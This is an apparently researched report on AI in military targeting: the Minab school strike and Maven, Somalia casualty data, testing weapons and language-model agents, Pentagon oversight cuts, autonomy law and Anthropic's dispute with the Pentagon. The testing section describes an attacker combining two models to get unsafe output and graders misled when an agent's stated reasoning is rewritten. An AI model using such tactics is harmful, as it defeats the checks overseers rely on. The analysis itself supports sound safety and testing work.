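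Ten specialists could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day either. Even without sleep, they would have had about 14 minutes per target, compared with 86 seconds for one specialist. The old team's advantage would have been in mapping schools before the war, so that they needed only to compare the map quickly with the target list. Such a map should include a school with a visible playground. The officials' claim therefore seems reasonable for Minab, though they were speaking about a whole year of operations and had been close to the programme they were defending.

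David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision. His assessment is not a finding of the inquiry, but it fits Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing human decisions. It doesn't rule out heavy reliance on AI, because people who make the final decision are still subject to automation bias. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question machine recommendations. In Minab, they also needed information that could contradict the recommendation, because a strike on an IRGC facility looks normal if the only file on screen describes the target as one.

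The published evidence best supports the stale record as the cause, because without it the site would not have looked like a military target. Reliance on Maven and the loss of specialists would explain why nobody caught the error. These two factors also reinforce each other, since a command with one specialist left has more reason to hope that the software will detect problems.

### What changed afterwards

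Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity around possible targets and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

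These changes address the failure in Minab fairly directly, and they show that an automated check was feasible within months. They don't prove that the earlier software was defective, since Palantir may have added a feature that nobody had ordered before. Lewis told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

Such a check could also take little staff time. If it flagged 5% of a 1,000-target list, staff would have 50 sites to examine. At 29 minutes each, that is about 24 hours of work, or three people for one eight-hour shift. The greater risk is that reviewers may treat the absence of a flag on the other 950 sites as evidence that those sites are military. Central Command staff reportedly made that mistake in February, when Maven had no such feature. There are no public figures on how many wrong records the new check finds.

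Judging a building's use also relies on image recognition, which has the weaknesses described earlier. A school without a playground, or a clinic in a former barracks, may look much like the military buildings around it from above. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that the list be compared with public map services. This would help where a map names the building.

Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself. If an analyst removes a flagged school from one list but nobody changes the database entry, the wrong label can reappear in the next list or in another program. An analyst's correction in 2019 failed because two systems were not connected, so a link that carries corrections back to the database may be more useful than a better recommendation.

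### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Minab is one case, and one case can't show whether AI targeting generally raises or lowers the number of civilians killed. Shabibi, in the November 2026 analysis for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars that also described the Barisha raid, looked for a wider pattern. The data come from Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

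| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths goes with the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the later period would have had

$$153 \times \frac{25}{64} \approx 60 \text{ deaths}$$

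The larger number of strikes would account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this could be chance. With numbers this small, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each of these changes would tend to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without any software.

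Shabibi acknowledges these other factors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the analysis can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't. Special operations troops in Somalia also disconnected the early software for a time, so it can't have caused deaths there during that period.

Maven could still have contributed, because its aims included finding more targets and speeding up strikes. Manson's book reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, though these figures may not apply to Somalia. Shabibi mainly concludes that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is more modest than the headline and better supported. The same data can't show that Maven increased harm either.

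Even a clear result from Somalia would be weak evidence about Iran. The software there picked out people and vehicles in drone video, while the Maven Smart System of 2026 also ranks fixed sites from databases. A more useful test would compare strikes made under the same rules, recording which ones relied on Maven's recommendations and investigating the civilian toll of each. Only the Pentagon could supply most of those records. Lewis considers checking the results of strikes more important than whether a person or a machine decides, because a military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

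### More strikes without victory

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, disputes that fast targeting wins wars sooner, a claim advocates might use to argue that it saves lives overall. He told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." On this view, the software helps staff generate as many high-value targets as possible but doesn't show whether striking more of them achieves the aim of the war.

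The course of the war fits that criticism. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor reports, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. In July, Admiral Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list. When few targets remain, identifying more of them faster has little value unless there are new sites worth striking. Pressure to refill the list could also lead staff to choose sites with weaker evidence behind them, although nothing public shows that this happened.

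O'Connor's comparisons suggest that AI didn't create the problem. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and shifting objectives often led to indecisive results. A slower campaign against Iran might have ended no better. Commanders can also have good military reasons to strike many sites on the first day, before the enemy moves equipment or people, but this applies much less to a fixed building whose file is years out of date.

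## Testing weapons that contain learned components

Maven's check for outdated target records was added only after the strike on the Minab school. Armed forces test weapons to find such gaps earlier. A test is useful only to the extent that it resembles the war that follows, and it is harder to know how close that resemblance must be when a weapon contains a learned component.

### What a test has to show

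The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of weapon test. In developmental tests, contractors and the government check the design before production. In operational tests, the government checks whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests measure how well the weapon destroys targets and survives hits. In an operational test of the air-defence battery from the earlier sections, an ordinary crew might spend a week defending a base against target drones.

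Test results support a decision to field the weapon only as part of a larger case, which Richard and colleagues divide into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the battery correctly identifies 99% of aircraft within 40 km, and the evidence might be 300 test flights. The argument has to explain why the battery's performance in those flights is a guide to its performance in the next war.

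Physics implies that a rocket motor that burned properly at −30 °C and at +50 °C will very probably burn properly at 10 °C. Testers use the same reasoning when they group inputs that should produce the same behaviour and test a few from each group. This reasoning is much less reliable for neural networks. Two images that look alike to a person can get different labels, and the networks in Shaya's radar tests lost most of their accuracy when only the scenery and its clutter changed.

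Testers also have to measure the right thing. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that is ordered to reduce the enemy's presence and judges that presence by the sound of gunfire. It starts attacking building sites and firework displays because they are loud too. The system would still get a perfect score on a test range where gunfire was the only loud noise.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the battery completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a run would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For 95% confidence, testers look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

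$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

So 300 flawless trials still allow a failure rate of about 1%, or ten failures in 1,000 engagements. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure raises the requirement. To show a rate below 1% with one failure on record, the team needs about 473 trials.

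These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials consist of ten passes on each of 30 days, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the day's weather, the team has closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The failure rate could then be as high as 9.5%.

An enemy can make a network fail far more often in combat than it did in tests. Every copy of a network has the same weights, so all copies fail on the same inputs. Suppose the network misses drones only when they approach out of a low sun, which happens in 1% of test flights. Once the enemy notices, every drone may come from that direction, and the failure rate could approach 100%. Random defects in rocket motors are less dangerous because the enemy can't choose which interceptors fail.

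A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but those trials only measure performance in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a condition that occurs in one real engagement in 50, and the network always fails in that condition, its failure rate in real engagements is at least 2%, however many simulated trials it passes.

### Errors along the chain

A weapon system also has to get several steps right in a row. Suppose detection, tracking, identification, threat assessment and weapon assignment are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. The whole chain is then right

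$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. To bring the chain back to 95%, each link would have to be right about 99% of the time, and showing that for a single link takes about 300 trials without an error. An agent that works through a long task has the same problem within one program. With 20 steps that are each 99% reliable, it gets through all of them 82% of the time.

In practice, the links share causes of error. Suppose fog covers the base on one day in ten, and each link is right 99% of the time on clear days and 59% in fog. Each link is still right 95% of the time on average.

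| Conditions | Each link right | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (90% of days) | 99% | 95% |
| Fog (10% of days) | 59% | 7% |
| All days | 95% | 86% |

The average is better than 77% because the errors cluster in the same engagements. But the battery hardly works in fog, and an enemy who knows this will attack in fog. The crew could not use either the 77% or the 86% to predict how the battery would perform in that attack.

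Testing each component separately can also hide problems in how they work together. Testers usually give the threat-assessment program correct labels with typical confidence scores. In use, the program gets its labels and scores from the identification network, and in bad weather the scores may be far from typical even when the labels are correct.

### Why agents are harder to test

The study by Richard and colleagues covers language-model agents that use tools and keep a memory, such as those in Agent Network, but not simpler learned components such as a missile's image recognition. The team took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they grouped into four clusters, and they think agents weaken all eight.

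Three of the assumptions concern *specifiability*. Testers need to describe in advance what the system can do, what information it will receive and which other systems it will connect to. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. Both proposals are reassignments, so a tester who puts them in one class might check only the first, even though the second would leave the attacking force exposed.

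*Stability* covers three more: repeated trials should sample the same process, old results should stay valid until somebody changes the system, and the system's goal should stay fixed. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent stores its inferences with the observations and doesn't mark which is which. If it inferred that a boat was harmless, an officer three watches later may mistake that for a sensor report. By then the agent behaves differently from when it passed the test, but nobody has updated the software, so nothing prompts a new test.

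*Composability* is the assumption that testing the parts of a system provides evidence about the whole. In another scenario, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but they assume different timetables, and the conflict appears only when a fourth agent combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker used two language models together and got unsafe output 43% of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment shows that two models can pass tests separately and still be unsafe together. Because the attacker combined them on purpose, the 43% is little evidence of how often agents would go wrong by accident.

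The last assumption, *supervisability*, is that a person can understand the system and stop it in time. One agent in the study proposes new tasks whenever a unit's status changes, so the pace of the fighting determines how many proposals an officer has to approve. A test during a quiet exercise, in which an officer reads each proposal carefully, would not show what the same officer does during a major attack, when proposals arrive fastest.

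Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent, and they acknowledge that secret programmes may already have better methods. How poorly the assumptions fit an agent also depends on its design. If the naval agent started every watch with an empty memory, testers could rely on their results for much longer, but the next officer would lose the picture that the agent is meant to preserve. A buyer could reasonably accept that loss for an agent that proposes targets and refuse it for one that tracks fuel.

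### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, including these four:

- The agent is reliable in a declared role and under declared conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable.
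- Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out.
- The variation between repeated runs of the same task stays within a measured range.

Developers of self-driving cars declare the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle, then sample test scenarios from those conditions. This method is harder to apply in war, because an enemy will try to push the agent outside its declared conditions.

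Judging an agent's steps is laborious, so developers often have a second language model grade the record of them. These graders are easy to mislead. In research cited by Richard and colleagues, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised a grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend such graders for exploration and for sorting cases, but don't consider them good enough for certification.

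For weapons, the fixed rules are probably the most useful of the four. A rule might be that no plan may assign an interceptor to a track unless an officer has declared that track hostile. An ordinary program can check every plan against this rule, however the agent produced the plan, and testers can examine the program by ordinary methods. The program can't detect whether the officer declared the right track hostile. It also can't determine whether a plan is wise, because nobody can write that down as an exact rule.

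Colijn and Podar are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons, partly because testers can't measure failures they haven't thought of. That limit applies to every complex weapon, with or without AI. It is a strong reason for caution with an agent that chooses its own tools and sources. But testers can cover far more of what might happen with a steering controller that has a dozen inputs and one task, so the conclusion seems too broad for that case.

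### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

No test covers every situation, so engineers also try to build systems that detect unfamiliar conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews ways to do this for civilian machines such as self-driving cars. Developers first specify the conditions in which the machine should work. A monitor then runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when an input differs too much from what they planned for.

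A very simple monitor could use brightness alone. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, a night image with a brightness of 30 is 4.5 standard deviations away:

$$\frac{|30 - 120|}{20} = 4.5$$

With a limit of three, the monitor would flag the night image. Real monitors compare many features at once, often taken from inside the network, but many use the same idea of distance.

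Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate three reasons a network can fail to handle an input. A Chinese sign is outside the declared operating conditions of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The training procedure can also fail to teach the network a sign that was in the data. A distance monitor has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but it will probably miss the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images.

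The same weakness matters more for weapons. An alarm for unusual inputs would miss a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. It would also miss an airliner with a broken transponder, which produces an ordinary track, and the Minab record, which looked like any other record of a military site.

Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second raises a false alarm about every three seconds.

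Developers also have to decide what the weapon does after an alarm. A car can slow down and stop, but an interceptor has no equally safe option. If it breaks off whenever its view looks unusual, it will avoid hitting some wrong targets, but the enemy will also have a reason to make every missile look unusual.

### Monitoring, retesting and expiry dates

After a system enters service, its operators can compare its performance with the test results, but changes take longer to detect when failures are rare. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the operators would expect two failures in 100 engagements instead of one. But even at the old rate, there is about a 26% chance of two or more failures in 100 engagements, so the operators couldn't tell from two failures whether the failure rate had changed.

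The crew also has to find out which engagements were failures. After a strike on a distant building, there may be no check on who was inside. Without that information, a monitor can only track substitutes such as confidence scores or the number of alarms. Some monitors continually update their baseline for normal behaviour using recent data. Richard and colleagues warn that a slow decline can then become part of the baseline and go unnoticed.

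Developers update networks often, and after each update they have to decide which old test results still apply. They usually rerun a fixed set of earlier tests. Suppose the old version classified 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an update corrects 30 of its errors but introduces 20 new ones. The score rises to 970. If the 20 new errors are all on images of ambulances, the update has made the weapon more dangerous, but testers will notice only if they look at the individual errors. Fixed tests also can't reveal errors on images that aren't in the set.

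Full retesting may take too long during a war. A team that can run 50 realistic trials a week needs six weeks to run 300. An army that updates its drones every two weeks would have three newer versions by then.

For agents whose memory changes them between updates, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed testing. Operators would regularly give the copy a sample of the working agent's inputs and compare the two agents' outputs. A growing difference would show that the working agent's accumulated memory had altered its behaviour. The comparison would not reveal errors caused by a new enemy decoy that fools both versions in the same way.

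Another proposal is to let test evidence expire, so that a certificate lapses unless somebody renews it. Richard and colleagues want defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. An expiry date alone is crude, because the enemy may change tactics the day after the test. It is better to tie expiry to events such as a move to a new region, a new sensor, a new kind of decoy or an additional agent in a team. Someone still has to notice the event, and a commander who has no replacement for the weapon will be tempted to extend an expired certificate.

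Expiry and retesting also apply to one system at a time, but systems built on the same language model can all fail for the same reason. Richard and colleagues propose buying from different suppliers to reduce that risk.

### Who does the testing

This testing needs staff. The US armed services run most weapon tests themselves. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has overseen operational tests for more than four decades and also oversees live-fire tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to its staff. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons.

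The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show the effect:

| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

That is about three programmes per position before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. If the list had stayed at 265 programmes, the figure would have been nearly six. The list shrank by 92 partly because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E removed the rest because it decided they no longer needed its oversight, but the public figures don't show how many those were.

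Lost expertise may matter more than the ratio. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), DOT&E staff said they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this made undocumented shortfalls in new weapons more likely. They mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which testers need to judge whether a drone can withstand jamming. Losing half their office's positions may have influenced their views, but they also know the work first-hand.

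The office also relied on outside analysts. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Pentagon ended all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for DOT&E. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's former head of weapons buying, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that such experts were people "you can't just grab off the street". In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E called for the department to recruit and keep people skilled in AI and software.

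Outsiders now see less of the test results. LaPlante had argued that the office's annual report held everyone more accountable because the press and Congress read it. In August 2026, two members of Congress protested that DOT&E had removed all public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). By May 2026, well after the deadline, DOT&E had also not delivered a required report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing (Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

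In an October 2026 audit, GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks of using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after fielding. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so a survey of ten can't establish how common this is. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when not knowing this is more excusable. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions.

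### Fielding early and learning in use

There is a serious case for testing less before a weapon enters service. An enemy's tactics can change within weeks, so a long test may certify a weapon against tactics the enemy no longer uses. Combat also exposes a weapon to weather, jamming and decoys that no test range fully reproduces. Delay also causes deaths if it leaves soldiers with worse weapons. NPR reports that Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

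The trade-off depends on what an error costs. Suppose ten attack drones a month fly at a base. The current defence stops seven and a new one would stop nine, and each drone that gets through kills one person on average. Fielding the new system six months earlier saves 12 lives. If the system shot down an airliner with 290 people on board, as the Vincennes did, that would outweigh the gain many times over. The six months of testing are therefore worth their cost if they reduce the chance of such a disaster by more than

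$$\frac{12}{290} \approx 4\%$$

that is, by about four percentage points over the system's life. Far from any air route, the chance may be too small for testing to reduce it by that much, and fielding early would be the better choice. Near an airport, the argument for testing is much stronger.

It also matters who is harmed by an error. When software that steers a small drone onto a vehicle misses, the army usually loses a drone and tries again, whereas an error by software that proposes buildings for attack can kill the people inside.

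Fielding early also moves the 300 trials to the battlefield. If the system's true error rate is 5%, the first 300 engagements will include about 15 errors, and the army learns from them only if somebody investigates each one and passes on the result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommends that the Pentagon change its policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. The Pentagon agreed, which suggests that it wasn't collecting them consistently.

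Shorter testing may save less time than its supporters expect. In 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes took an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, so six months of testing would be about 4% of the total. It also found that testing is often blamed for delays caused by unrealistic plans. GAO wants testers to join programmes at the start and test each version as it appears, so that they find faults before these become expensive to fix. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight.

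Armies can get some of the benefit of early use at lower risk by running new software in the background. An air-defense battery's network could score every real track for a few months while the crew worked as before, without seeing the scores. Analysts could then compare the scores with what the aircraft turned out to be, which would give them thousands of realistic trials in which the network's errors couldn't hurt anyone. These trials would not show how far a crew trusts the scores under pressure, or how an enemy responds once the scores determine what the battery fires at.

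## Legal, policy and design limits on machine-speed decisions

Governments decide through law and policy how much checking a crew must do before it fires, and which attacks should wait for a person. Tests can show how often a weapon picks the wrong target, but they can't settle those questions. Engineers can build some of the answers into the weapon.

### What the law asks of a person who relies on a recommendation

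The law of armed conflict imposes the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution on anyone who attacks. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The duties apply to people, so an officer who follows a program's recommendation is still responsible for the decision.

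Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires treating people as civilians and places such as schools and houses as civilian objects. The officer must therefore ask whether the evidence behind a recommendation removes the doubt. A score alone is seldom enough. In the earlier calibration example, a track scored at 0.90 had less than a 1% chance of being hostile. The law sets no numerical threshold. If every building on a list of 100 were 90% likely to be military, about ten would be civilian, and a planner who approved the whole list at once would skip the judgment each building requires.

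Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help estimate the harm, for example by predicting how many people are in a building at different hours, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge gives a large advantage when enemy tanks are about to cross it and very little once they have crossed. A program that ranked the bridge as a target yesterday may have no data on whether the tanks have crossed since.

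Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Someone using decision support has to verify the target with evidence other than the recommendation, such as a recent image of the school in Minab. A pilot whose radio link fails can no longer cancel the attack, so the pilot has to meet the duty earlier, by choosing a target and a moment at which little is likely to change during the final approach.

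Which checks are feasible depends on the time available. A crew with 30 seconds can't reasonably be blamed for not telephoning three airports. But a staff that decides to strike 1,000 sites in a day has created its own shortage of time, so lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking a building that can't move. Even where surprise justifies striking many sites at once, the staff can check them before the war starts.

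### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules for its own weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the department revised in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by the operator's role:

| Category | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a "specific target group" | Usually none |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an engagement | Yes, except for some defensive systems |
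| Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Yes |

A drone that keeps flying at the vehicle its pilot chose is semi-autonomous, even after the link fails. Target groups are less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the directive gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, without explaining how tightly bounded a group has to be. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. May the drones hunt for them one by one? At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km from where it started, so the search area could cover

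$$\pi \times 10^2 \approx 314 \text{ km}^2$$

After 40 minutes, the area would be four times as large. It may also contain tractors, ambulances and friendly tanks, and an operator who approved an attack on one formation has hardly selected them as targets.

Every weapon under the directive must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the surroundings. Exercising judgment also does not require controlling every shot. An officer who decides when and where to switch on a ship's automatic gun has exercised judgment, even if the gun then fires by itself.

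That flexibility suits the time available for interception, since one fixed rule would work for either the slow drone or the fast missile but not both. However, an inspector who thinks four seconds and a single button are not enough cannot cite a provision that requires more.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before its development starts. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons must also pass realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from its operator. If machine learning changes how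 a system operates, testers must examine it again.

The directive has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Supervised automatic systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review as long as they don't select people as targets, so the air-defence battery from the earlier sections wouldn't need it either. This exemption seems reasonable for a gun that fires only at objects flying just above the sea, but less reasonable for a battery beside an airport.

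A bigger gap concerns software that only advises. Maven is not a weapon, and Just Security finds it unclear how agents that propose courses of action would be classified. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under review. Both this approach and the criteria that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose would cover harmful advice but blur the difference between advising and firing.

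The directive bans no category of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly officials apply the review. The department has disclosed little about this, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

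The British government has said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, a commitment the United States has not made. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle, though "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate", the word used in US policy. The British policy also accepts that people can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance, so Britain, like the United States, can run automatic Phalanx guns on its warships.

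### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a working stop button might meet that definition even if nobody approves its attacks.

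The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive seems to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one privately. By law, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. Another provision, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires the same notice for each waiver, with its rationale and expected duration. Members of Congress may therefore know about changes or waivers that the public does not.

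US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire. Gallego questioned whether 90 days is enough time to analyse such risks, and warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, after which a host country could restrict American use of its bases or airspace. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March, although no public account attributes the incident to AI.

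*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would put the directive's review process into law and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to target one. It would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans accepted the Democrats' text, but the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered final passage uncertain.

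The target-selection records may be the most useful part. A neural network has no rules for accident investigators to read, so a log of its inputs and outputs would be the nearest substitute. The draft assigns the checking of these weapons to DOT&E, the test office that Hegseth cut in 2025. According to Liang, the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds.

### The talks in Geneva

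Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. The result could be a treaty, a political declaration or no agreement.

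About 100 countries wanted a legally binding text soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and ABC News reports that both countries want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

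Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening formal negotiations. Their proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, which lets any one country block a decision. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer told the Associated Press. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it might also be seen as disappointing, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

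The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For the rest, it recommends limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommends using them only where no civilians are present and a person can step in. Phalanx guns on a warship far from civilian traffic could probably meet those limits. The limits would not apply to Maven, because a person decides on each strike, or to a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot picked.

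Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as the countries behind the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. It could be strict but wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, probably including the United States, Russia and Israel. A consensus text under the convention might include those countries but demand little. The September characterization, which identifies systems by what they can do, gives negotiators a common starting point, but agreeing on which uses to forbid is harder.

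### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objections

The American company Anthropic tried to restrict military use of its Claude models by contract. Its terms excluded their use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions, months of negotiation failed, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

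Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that a vendor's restrictions could compromise military operations, and Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) also reports that OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action.

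Anthropic sued in two courts over two designations made under different laws. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin struck one down. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The Pentagon can still stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but Lin blocked the wider punishment, including an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

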